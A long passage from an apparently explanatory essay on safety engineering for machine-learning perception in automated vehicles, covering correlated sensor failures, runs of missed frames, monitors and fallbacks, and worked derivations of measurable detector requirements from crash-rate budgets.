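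If two channels each miss one person in 1,000, and a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that blinds both, such as heavy spray from a lorry, that cause alone makes both channels miss one person in 10,000. The remaining misses, nine in 10,000 for each channel, coincide by chance less than once in a million encounters. In general, if each channel misses a fraction p of people and a share s of those misses has a common cause, the probability that both miss is sp + ((1 − s)p)².

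| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 60% | 1 in 1,700 |

If the channels share a tenth of their misses, the pair misses 100 times as often as its budget allows. Halving the misses unique to each channel only improves the pair's miss rate from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 10,000, while halving the shared misses improves it to about 1 in 20,000. Spending on a better detector may therefore improve safety less than adding a wiper to the radar cover to reduce shared misses.

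A second channel also adds false alarms if the car brakes whenever either channel detects a person. If the car brakes only when both do, false alarms become rare, but the two channels' misses add up to nearly two in 1,000. Three channels with a two-out-of-three vote reduce both kinds of error, provided the errors are independent, but they require another sensor.

### How often channels fail together

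Engineers knew about shared failures long before machine learning. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes experiments with conventional software, sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others. In these experiments, diverse versions failed together less often than identical ones would, but the improvement was usually much smaller than it would have been if their failures were independent.

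Gottschalk and colleagues tested pairs of small neural networks on handwritten letters and on small photographs. The correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide, was between 0.57 and 0.74. Using different architectures made almost no difference. Training on separate data lowered the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58, but it also made the networks less accurate. When error rates are small, correlation has nearly the same effect as the shared portion in the table, so two such networks would be near the bottom row.

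These were toy tasks in which both networks saw the same image. Physically different sensors should have less correlated errors, and there is now some evidence that they do. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on camera images and another on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and checked whether each detector found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If their errors had been independent, 2.9% of these objects would have been missed by both. The actual figure was 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16.

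Across all distances, 37.1% of pedestrians were missed by both detectors, compared with the 29.4% expected if their errors had been independent. These rates are high partly because they come from single frames, include people who were far away or largely hidden, and count a badly placed box as a miss. Distance also contributes to the correlation, because a faraway pedestrian is hard for both sensors to detect. The study does not show whether the correlation would stay at 0.16 for production detectors that each miss one object in 1,000. If it did, both detectors would miss the same object about once in every 6,200 objects.

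*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults in cameras, lidar and radar. Dirt on the protective cover, condensation, and vibration that shifts the sensors relative to one another can each degrade all three. The paper does not estimate how often several sensors are degraded at once. It also points out that sensor-fusion software can hide a degraded sensor without identifying it. A car could then lose its second channel and keep driving as if it still had two.

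It is difficult to show by testing that the perception component meets its safety target. In the most lenient case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, testing it directly takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Splitting the task between two independent channels cuts this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between the channels raises it to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly.

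An argument for redundancy must therefore rest partly on physical reasoning about what could make both channels fail together. Engineers can also deliberately introduce the causes they have thought of. For example, Possenti and colleagues published 94 software routines that add such faults to recorded sensor data.

### Tracking over time

A tracker can ignore a box that appears in only one frame, and can keep tracking an object that the detector misses in one frame. In *Weighted Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model for Roadside LiDAR Object Detection* (2022), the software confirms an object after detecting it in six consecutive frames and deletes it if it was missing from seven of the last eight.

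At ten frames a second, waiting for six detections in a row takes half a second from the first frame to the sixth, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres. The requirement is also hard to meet. A detector that finds a person in 90% of frames, with its misses scattered at random, detects them in all of the first six frames only 53% of the time. A pedestrian who has left the road can also stay on the list for most of a second.

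Smoothing also steadies the estimate of an object's heading. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) found that smoothing cut the error from 10.45 to 2.36 degrees at an intersection in New York.

No tracker can correct an error that persists across frames, such as one caused by a dark coat against a wet road or by a litter bin that looks like a child in frame after frame. Consecutive images are the extreme case of two channels whose errors share a cause.

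### Rule-based guards

A guard is a simple rule outside the model that blocks or overrides dangerous outputs. The car might slow to 30 km/h before every crossing on its map, whatever the detector outputs. Engineers can inspect such a rule line by line, and it doesn't depend on the model's training data. They write most guards by hand but can also generate monitors from a formal model of the system.

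A guard covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw and could specify. It also depends on accurate inputs. For example, its map may lack a crossing painted last week.

A guard can make frequent needless interventions. One that blocked every hazardous recommendation by the retrained AI Clinician would intervene in about one of every 52 decisions. Doctors may have had good reasons for some of the same choices, so they might soon ask for a way to switch the guard off.

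### Rejecting inputs the model cannot handle

In Hawkins's example, software in front of the model can reject images that are too dark, too noisy, or have dead pixels, and a rejection can trigger a safe state. This is a simple way to catch a damaged camera, but it does not catch a sharp, well-lit image of something the model has never seen.

The National Academies want each learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. But a network tends to learn only the features its training task requires. If a new kind of vehicle differs from familiar ones in features the network has not learned, the detector may not raise an alarm. The detector's error rate is also hard to measure, because that would require a representative sample of novel inputs that have not yet occurred.

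Another check is to see whether slightly altering the input changes the model's answer. *Safety* suggests passing unstable cases to a backup system or a person, but warns that rigorous versions of this check can take as much computing as several thousand runs of the model, which makes them hard to use in a moving car.

A learned detector that signals when the car has left its ODD also makes errors. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a motorway, but judging fog or rain probably requires a camera and a learned model. The National Academies propose training the detector on examples from all around the edge of the ODD, then choosing a threshold that catches essentially every departure at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

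Suppose a car is outside its operational design domain (ODD) for one minute in 1,000, and its ODD detector catches 99% of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. It will raise about ten false alarms for every correct one, which may be hard to tolerate. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) therefore treats an ODD detector as an AI component in its own right and derives safety requirements for it.

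### Falling back to a safe state

A monitor is useful only if the car can do something safe when the alarm sounds. With driver assistance, the car can hand control to the driver, but a car that no longer has the driver as a fallback must reach safety by itself. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, as extending safety engineering to such cars.

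A car that stops in a live traffic lane is still a hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight, so stopping is not always safe or possible, even when it is the obvious choice. The chemical reactor that Leveson described overheated because its designers had assumed that freezing the controls was always safe.

Fallbacks use up part of the risk budget. If one emergency stop in 10,000 ends in a rear-end crash, a monitor that needlessly stops each car once a week would cause about one crash a week in a fleet of 10,000 cars.

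A milder response to uncertainty often works better. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies would have the car slow down and approach, since a closer view may resolve the doubt. At night, the car could turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should leave plenty of room. These responses require the model to provide an accurate estimate of its uncertainty.

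### Human review

Human review suits decisions that can wait. A radiologist can check a scan the model has passed as clear and may notice something it missed, but nobody has time to review a car's braking decision when the car has two seconds to brake.

Human review takes time, but the larger problem is keeping the reviewer attentive, as the Tempe operator's behaviour showed. If a model is wrong on one scan in 500 and a doctor reviews 50 scans a day, she sees an error about once every ten working days. Her other checks find nothing wrong, which makes it harder to stay attentive. Improving the model makes this worse because errors become rarer. A safety argument that multiplies the model's error rate by the error rate of a fresh, alert doctor will therefore be too optimistic.

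The doctor and the model can also fail for the same reason. A faint tumour is hard for both to detect, and a doctor who sees the model's answer first may be less inclined to look for another. Having her record her own finding first would make the two more independent, but would lose much of the time the model was supposed to save. *Safety* suggests that development teams deliberately insert wrong predictions, so that they have to build a system that can withstand them. A hospital should not try this on real patients, but could do it with old scans.

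With language models, developers often replace the human reviewer with a second model. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this by having pairs of models judge the same claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the models' internal verdicts another way.

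Better models may not prevent shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Larger panels of models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A hospital that has one language model check another's summaries for omitted allergies should measure how often both miss the same allergy.

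### What the teams have to tell each other

The people who divide the safety target usually don't train the model, so ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what the two groups must exchange. Hawkins sets out the main points.

The vehicle team passes requirements to the AI team, which refines them. Each refined requirement must trace back either to something the AI team received, such as a safety requirement or a critical scenario, or to a known cause of the model's errors. The team must also justify why meeting the refined requirements would be enough. According to ISO, the specification applies both to AI that performs a function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it covers a learned ODD detector as well as the pedestrian detector.

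The AI team must report upward any requirements that the system does not fully meet, or meets for only some of the inputs it is supposed to handle. The report must link each known weakness to the conditions that trigger it.

For the car at the crossing, a useful report might state that the model finds 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres by day, but 85% of those in dark clothing on wet roads after sunset. An average recall of 98% over all conditions would hide the problem. If the vehicle team knows the conditions, it can lower the car's speed on wet nights, add a thermal camera, remove wet nights from the ODD, or reject the model and ask for better training data. The report should also include limits like the one in Hawkins's example, where the chosen stop-sign model reaches its required score only up to a certain density of artificial haze.

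These reports also help identify shared causes of misses. If the camera team and the lidar team both list heavy rain, the vehicle team knows that it should not multiply the two sensors' miss rates in that condition. It will notice the overlap only if both teams describe conditions in the same terms.

### Networks without an interface

Everything so far assumes that the detector outputs bounding boxes on which engineers can set requirements. Developers train an end-to-end driving network as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands, and it may never represent a pedestrian as a box. Without boxes, engineers can't apply a requirement to detect 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres, and they can't easily tell whether a bad plan came from a perception error or a planning error.

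Many recent driving networks keep some intermediate outputs, such as detected objects, and are trained on these and the plan together. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed how the detection part of one such network, SparseDrive, was trained, so that errors on the side of an object nearest the car counted for more. They left the rest of the training objective unchanged. The collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. The general detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so choosing between the two versions on that score would have meant picking the one with more collisions.

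This suggests that a perception requirement can still be worth setting inside an end-to-end network. The evidence is limited, because the team scored the plans against recorded drives, in which other road users cannot react to them. Later layers can also use internal signals that never appear in the boxes, so a network could detect the woman perfectly and still plan a path through her.

Engineers can instead move the requirement to the output, for example by requiring that the planned path never pass within a metre of a person. A guard can check each path before the car follows it. But the guard needs a detector to locate people, and that detector needs a requirement of the usual kind. If the detector uses the same cameras as the main network, both will miss some of the same people.

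*UniSTPA* (2025) proposes a safety analysis framework for end-to-end driving. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) suits such networks because braking too late is dangerous whether or not the network contains a detector. Engineers can use it to decide which commands to forbid, but not how to divide the allowed failure rate between perception and planning. If they cannot divide it, the limit of one failure in a million encounters applies to the whole network together with any guard around it.

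## Deriving measurable requirements for the model

A budget such as one missed pedestrian in a million encounters is of little direct use to the engineers who train the detector, because they score the detector image by image and one encounter can contain a hundred images. Somebody has to convert the budget into figures the engineers can measure on a test set, and the conversion depends heavily on whether the model's errors occur singly or in clusters.

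Published examples of the whole conversion are rare. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) are each presented as the first work of their kind. An older, simpler example concerns a pedestrian crossing.

### Stopping at a crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start with a requirement on the whole car: it must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The car drives on UK roads in daylight at up to 60 km/h, and its camera delivers 30 images a second. To keep the example simple, they assume that people cross only at the crossing and that anyone within a metre of it intends to cross. They then derive three performance requirements for the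 object detector:

- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position.
- It does not miss any object in more than 1 in 5 frames.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 cm of their actual position.

The 50 metres is meant to be the distance the car needs for a comfortable stop. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h every second, so a car at 60 km/h stops in three seconds. Its average speed while braking is 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres a second, so it covers 25 metres, half the stated distance.

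The paper does not explain the other 25 metres. They may be an allowance for reaction, which would give the car 1.5 seconds between seeing the pedestrian and starting to brake. They may also be a mistake, because a car that drives at 60 km/h for three seconds without slowing covers exactly 50 metres. Anyone who reuses the figure needs to know which it is, because if it is pure braking distance, the distance travelled during the reaction time has to be added.

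The braking rate is also fairly high. Losing 20 km/h a second is a deceleration of 5.6 m/s², not far below the 7 m/s² emergency threshold in Uber's software. At a gentler 3 m/s², braking alone takes 46 metres, so a 50-metre requirement leaves the car about 0.2 seconds to react.

The second requirement is ambiguous. It could set an average recall of 80%, in which case a detector could find a woman in eight seconds of video, lose her for the next two, and still comply. Or it could apply to every stretch of five consecutive frames, so that the detector may miss her in at most one of the five. A detector that misses 20% of frames at random would break this stricter rule in 26% of five-frame stretches. To break it in fewer than one stretch in 10,000, the detector could miss only about 0.3% of frames, which means a recall of about 99.7%.

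Gauerhof and colleagues probably intended the stricter reading. They explain that the model may lack the computing power to identify every object in every frame, and that the next component ignores changes lasting a single frame. That explanation justifies tolerating one isolated miss, but not two seconds of misses. They did not test the requirement, because they had no access to a pipeline that could produce the evidence. They did find that, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, the model missed 29% of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall in the image and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels. No requirement in the paper limits this average, so the results can't be counted as a pass or a fail.

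The 50 cm limit comes from a judgement that it leaves enough margin, but it does not fit well with the assumption about who intends to cross. The detector could place a woman standing 60 cm from the crossing at 110 cm, and the car would then treat her as not intending to cross. To prevent this, either the planner would have to treat everyone within 1.5 metres as intending to cross, or the detector would have to be more precise.

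Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, reuse the crossing example and translate "correct position" into a limit on the boxes drawn in the image. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The crossing paper uses the same sentence as a rule for the people who label the training images. Neither document shows that 10% in the image corresponds to 50 cm on the road. If a car judged distance from the height of the box, a box 10% too tall would make a person 50 metres away seem about 4.5 metres too close. The car in the example has a stereo camera, which can measure distance another way, but a supplier using a single camera could meet the 10% limit and badly miss the 50 cm one.

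### Runs of missed frames

Suppose a detector misses a visible pedestrian in 5% of frames. If misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so whatever caused one miss is likely to cause the next. If a miss is followed by another 90% of the time, the probability of five in a row is 0.05 × 0.9⁴, or about 3%. That is about 100,000 times higher for the same 95% recall.

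| Frames missed in a row, at 30 a second | Misses independent | Each miss makes the next 90% likely | Each miss makes the next 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (0.17 seconds) | 0.00003% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 15 (0.5 seconds) | Practically zero | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 60 (2 seconds) | Practically zero | 0.01% | 2.8% |

All three detectors would get the same score on an ordinary test set. The last row shows the two-second gap that makes a missed pedestrian in a dark coat a hazard. An engineer cannot tell from recall alone whether such a gap will occur once in 35 encounters or never.

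*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses a model of this kind, a two-state Markov chain, to add missed detections to simulated drives. The states are "detected" and "missed", and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The researchers set the average share of missed frames and the average length of a gap separately. In the table, the average gap lasts 10 frames in the 90% column and 100 frames, more than three seconds, in the 99% column.

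Real errors are likely to cluster. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated. In one example, a laser-based detector had followed a car for some time and then lost it for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. A tracker that assumes independent misses at a rate of 5% would give the car only an 11% chance of still being there. When Motro and Ghosh allowed for misses that persist, the figure was 87.5%. The independence assumption therefore makes long gaps look impossible in calculations and also causes the tracker to drop real objects.

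Other papers report longer gaps. In a simulation in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a car turned a corner into low sun and its network missed a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, although she was clearly visible before and after the turn. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames of recorded driving data. Even if a detector missed half of all frames, it would miss every frame in fewer than one in 200 billion 38-frame sequences if the misses were independent.

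Some published calculations still assume that detections are independent from frame to frame. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) treats recall as the probability of detection in each frame and uses it to calculate how many frames a car needs to detect a person. At 95% recall, the average is 1.05 frames. For the detector in the last column of the table, the average is six frames, but even that is misleading, because the detector finds 19 people in 20 immediately and misses the other for about 100 more frames.

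Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, avoid the problem by setting requirements on sequences of errors. They begin with a driving scenario, such as turning left across the path of an oncoming car, and work out which sequences of errors would make the car turn too early. They then split the permitted crash probability into three factors:

crash probability = probability of the scenario × probability of a hazardous sequence in that scenario × probability that the sequence ends in a crash

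Only the middle factor depends mainly on the detector. Salay and colleagues divide it further by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or low sun, and use a separate rule for each condition to relate errors in single frames to errors across sequences. In rain, they treat errors in the oncoming car's position as independent from one frame to the next, so they multiply the probabilities. If the errors come from how the car's surface reflects light, they persist for the whole approach, so multiplying the probabilities would be wrong.

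This treatment of rain is plausible for falling drops but not for a drop that sits on the lens. Separating the conditions still helps, because errors that look random within one condition may look clustered when the conditions are mixed. It also gives the developers a target for each condition.

### Keeping a car in its lane

Shahbeigi and colleagues consider a car that steers itself along the middle of a lane on a US highway. A learned model finds the lane markings in each image, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is a constant 31 metres a second (112 km/h). The requirements run from the car down to the model:

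| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | A sideways position error above 0.66 m lasts for at most 143 frames in a row; the permitted failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate from old markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |
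| Model | Average mean squared error of correctly detected lanes below 0.66 m |

The perception requirements have a sensible form. A centred car has 0.95 metres of free lane on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves it 0.29 metres. The limit also applies to lasting errors, which push a car out of its lane. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivation of these numbers to a later paper.

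The frame rate is not stated, but 94 frames in 0.94 seconds implies 100 frames a second. The 143 frames then last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres. If a supplier fitted a camera with 30 frames a second, the same 143 frames would last 4.8 seconds, and the car would travel 148 metres. Setting the limit in seconds instead of frames would prevent this increase.

**Undetected lanes.** To keep extrapolation within 0.94 seconds, the model must report a lane at least once in every 94 frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues conclude that the share of frames without a reported lane must not exceed 0.798. They do not show the calculation, but if frames are independent and 79.8% of them have no reported lane, the probability of 94 such frames in a row is 0.798⁹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is the failure probability they use for the lane detector.

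By this reasoning, a lane detector could return nothing in four frames out of five and still be safe. But a car takes 32 seconds to cross a kilometre of fresh, unpainted asphalt, which is 3,200 frames in a row. Even a perfect model would exceed the limit there, because the count includes frames with no marking to find. Training cannot meet that part of the requirement, so it belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) or the tracker.

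Taking the 94th root also makes the result almost independent of the safety target. If society demanded a failure probability 1,000 times lower, the permitted share of frames without a lane would only fall from 0.798 to 0.741. A model requirement that barely changes with the safety target is a sign that an assumption in the derivation is wrong.

The targets for the car and for perception are probabilities per hour, but the calculation uses 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ as the failure probability for a single run of frames, and the paper shows no conversion between the two. An hour at 100 frames a second contains about 2,500 separate runs of 143 frames. If each had a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 320 times the perception budget and 150 times the budget for the whole car. Keeping the total at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would require a failure probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹³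 per run.

Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that errors can persist and use a different model for wrong outputs. They assume that the probability of an error grows by 5% with each frame and require the probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They report that the initial error rate must then be below 0.027, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973.

Multiplying 143 factors together, starting at 0.027 and making each 1.05 times the last, gives that figure. But the factors exceed 1 from about the 75th frame, and the last is 27.6. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not follow from a valid version of the model. With each factor capped at 1, the same model permits an initial error rate of about 24%. The mistake makes the requirement stricter, but this is not very reassuring, because the paper gives no evidence for the 5% growth. At 10% growth, the capped model permits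 about 14%.

The paper calculates that accuracy should be at least 0.973 but sets the requirement at 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. It explains that the stricter figure is "balanced against architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but gives no calculation. Mitigations elsewhere in the car can justify a weaker requirement on the model, but the derivation already includes the tracker's extrapolation, which should not be counted again. Validation results are a worse reason. If the model scored about 0.889 and its developers then adopted that score as the requirement, the requirement would describe the model's performance, not the performance needed for safety.

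For the recall and precision thresholds, the paper returns to the stricter limit of 2.7% errors. But a model with a recall of 0.910 misses 9% of the markings. If every frame contains a marking, the model is wrong in about 9% of frames, more than three times the limit. The thresholds keep errors below 2.7% only if fewer than three in ten frames contain a marking, which would be unusual on a highway.

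**Position error.** When position errors are in metres, their mean squared error is in square metres. Read as 0.66 m², the requirement permits a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres allowed by the requirement above it. If 0.66 metres is instead meant as a limit on the root mean squared error, the units are right, but about a third of normally distributed errors would still exceed 0.66 metres. An average over all images also cannot show whether the large errors are scattered or all fall within the same two seconds.

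The upper part of this derivation is worth copying, and so is its table linking every model requirement to the one above it, since those links made these checks possible. The thresholds for the model should not be reused. They also matter less than another point Shahbeigi and colleagues make, which is that some inputs make a model fail every time and no probability target can make such a failure acceptable. They would have developers remove the failure and repeat the safety process.

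### Detecting signs on a taxiway

Pai's example, which shows more of the derivation, is an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second, must detect the sign within 85 metres, and can brake at 6 m/s². The pilot has three seconds to react. The aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 while braking, which leaves the detector about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which it processes 12 images.

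The safety assessment permits 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight to detect a sign. An average flight encounters two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation. The component's software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If misses are independent and each has probability *p*, the probability of failure is the sum of

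C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ for k = 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires the network to miss a sign in no more than 10% of images, which is a recall of at least 0.9. At exactly 10%, the probability of failure is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the budget permits.

The arithmetic is correct, but it also assumes that the frames are independent. Pai acknowledges that they are not, since they come from one continuous video. In Pai's view the requirements are still valid, because the calculation only sets them, and engineers must then verify all of them on realistic, correlated data.

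This defence works only if engineers verify all of them. Suppose a network detects 90% of signs in every image of them and misses the other 10% in every image, perhaps because they are faded. Its recall is 0.9, as required, but it fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Meeting the requirement on single images therefore does not guarantee meeting the requirement on signs. The single-image requirement is a useful target during training, when developers want quick feedback, but the evidence for safety has to come from whole approaches to signs.

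Similarly, developers of the pedestrian detector can use recall per frame to compare versions of the model, but the final requirement should be based on how many pedestrians the car fails to detect in time.

### What a complete requirement contains

A conventional requirement for the lane detector might be "When lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their positions to the tracker." Shahbeigi and colleagues use this example to show what such a requirement lacks when the component is a learned model, which will sometimes be wrong. They propose a template with fields for the context, a measure, a threshold, the number of inputs, a probability of failure and a confidence. The table below applies the template to the car at the crossing, with invented figures.

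| Element | Example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Approaching a marked crossing at up to 50 km/h, by day or under street lights, on a dry or wet road, with a pedestrian within 1.5 m of the crossing | The developers can meet the figure with easy images |
| Measure | Whether the detector reports the pedestrian, and how far the reported position is from the actual one | "Detects" can mean a box anywhere in the image |
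| Threshold | A position error of at most 50 cm, in at least four frames out of five | Nobody can say whether a given result passes |
| Time window | Every sixth of a second (five frames), from 50 m away until the car stops or passes | An average hides long gaps |
| Failure probability | No more than 1 encounter in 1,000 breaks the rule | A single failure in the life of the fleet violates the requirement |
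| Confidence | Tests support the failure probability with 95% confidence | Ten successful encounters could count as proof |

The context can be limited to one part of the operational design domain, with further requirements covering the other parts. The failure probability needs a unit, such as per encounter or per hour. If that unit differs from the one used in the higher-level budget, the requirement should include a conversion.

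Structured language makes gaps like these easier to notice. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends FRET, a tool that turns restricted English into logical formulas, so that engineers can include probabilities. One of its examples is a runway detector that, once accurate, must remain accurate for ten time steps with a probability above 99%. In plain English, this is easy to confuse with being accurate in 99% of time steps, which is a much weaker requirement. If errors were independent, a detector that was right in 99% of steps would be right ten times in a row only about 90% of the time. It would need to be right in 99.9% of steps to meet the requirement.

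"Confidence" has several meanings. In the table, it is a statistical measure of how sure we can be from the tests that the true failure rate is below the limit. Shahbeigi and colleagues use the word for how much of the time a condition must hold, and leave the details to later work. The confidence score on a detector's box is an output of the network and is not evidence that the requirement holds.

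Salay and colleagues account for statistical confidence by adding a margin of z × √(m(1 − m)/N) to the error rate measured in a test, where *m* is the measured rate, *N* is the number of samples, and *z* is 2.58 for 99% confidence. If a detector misses 1% of 1,000 samples, the margin is 0.8 percentage points, so the safety argument should use 1.8%. The formula assumes independent samples. A thousand frames from ten encounters contain far less information than frames from a thousand encounters, so the real margin would be wider.

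Someone should check that meeting a requirement would make the car safe before anyone trains a model to meet it. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the two most common ways to do this are review by domain experts and simulation. In a simulation, engineers replace the model with an artificial component that meets the requirement and observe what the car does. It makes sense to let this component behave as badly as the wording allows. If the requirement is 80% recall, the component would detect a woman in the car's path for eight seconds and lose her for the two in which the car has to brake. If the simulated car hits her, the requirement is wrong, however well a real model might perform.

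### What counts as a pedestrian

All these requirements depend on a shared definition of "pedestrian". Most cases are clear, but a requirement also has to cover a child on a scooter, a man in a wheelchair, a worker half inside a manhole, and a person carrying a mattress. Uber's software never classified the woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe as a pedestrian. A recall requirement for "pedestrians" would have protected her only if the test data's labellers had counted people pushing bicycles as pedestrians.

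*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) calls "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. In ordinary software, a programmer would have to write a definition. A learned model gets its definition from examples, which depend on the labellers' judgement. The survey cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave only 81% of them the same label. Pedestrians are probably easier to label consistently than web pages, but a requirement of 99.9% recall has little meaning if labellers disagree about one person in a hundred.

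Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements that developers work with. Part of machine learning's appeal is that developers can leave some of the intended behavior unspecified and have the model learn it from data. This works for common cases, because the data contains many examples of them, but not for rare cases such as accidents.

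One answer is partial specification, which the survey traces to Salay and Czarnecki. Engineers do not try to define a pedestrian completely. They write down some properties that any correct answer must have, for example:

- A person does not vanish from the middle of an empty road between one frame and the next.
- A person does not move five metres in a thirtieth of a second.
- A person who is visible in an image remains a person if the image becomes slightly darker.

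The survey also mentions describing people by a wireframe of limbs and joints, which older pedestrian detectors used successfully. Engineers can test such properties on large amounts of video without labels, and a monitor can check some of them while the car is driving. The properties are necessary but not sufficient. A model that never detects a man in a wheelchair satisfies all three in the list, because it never reports him.

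A monitor can also check only the properties in its specification. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* checked whether a network's detections were confident and consistent over time. The network violated its safety requirement in 31 of 100 simulated runs without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor gave a warning in over 93% of those cases. The paper attributes one failure that the monitor missed to a gap in the specification, since the monitor had worked as specified.

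Engineers can sometimes write the requirement without defining "pedestrian". The car should not hit a person, a cow or a fallen ladder, so they can require it to detect any object above a certain size in its path. That requirement would have covered the woman in Tempe however the software classified her. It does not entirely replace the original requirement, because the car still has to predict where objects will go, and to do that it must distinguish people standing at the kerb from bollards.

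Perception contracts are a more mathematical way to avoid it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from the problem that learned modules have no specification, which makes the safety of any system containing them hard to analyse. For each true state of the system, a contract lists the set of outputs the model may produce. This set must contain the model's actual outputs, at least in some stated range of environments. The contract also refers to a set of states the car should never leave, such as all positions within the lane. For example, if a car is actually 20 cm left of the lane's centre, the contract might allow any estimate from 10 cm right to 50 cm left, provided that the controller would keep the car in its lane for every value in that range.

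This suits lane position well, because a surveyor can measure the true value and errors have a measurable size. It is less suitable for pedestrians, because checking the contract requires knowing whether a person was really there. For the worker in the manhole or the man behind the mattress, the answer again depends on who labels the image.

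## Computing which model errors the system can tolerate

Experts chose the 50 cm limit on position errors at the crossing by judgement, but engineers can sometimes calculate such a limit. They build a mathematical model of everything except the network, including the vehicle's motion, its controller and the states that count as unsafe, and let the network's output take any value. They then compute which outputs keep the vehicle safe. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, so they can do it before training the network.

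### A car that can survive one mistake

In a hypothetical car, a network estimates the car's position in the lane ten times a second. A wrong estimate makes the car drift to one side, and the next correct one brings it back. The car leaves the lane only after two wrong estimates in a row make it drift to the same side.

| Network | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth estimate is wrong | 90% | Never leaves the lane |
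| 90 correct estimates, then ten wrong ones to the left | 90% | Leaves the lane at the 92nd estimate, after about 9 seconds |
| Every other estimate is wrong | 50% | Never leaves the lane |
| Every estimate is wrong, alternately to the left and right | 0% | Never leaves the lane |

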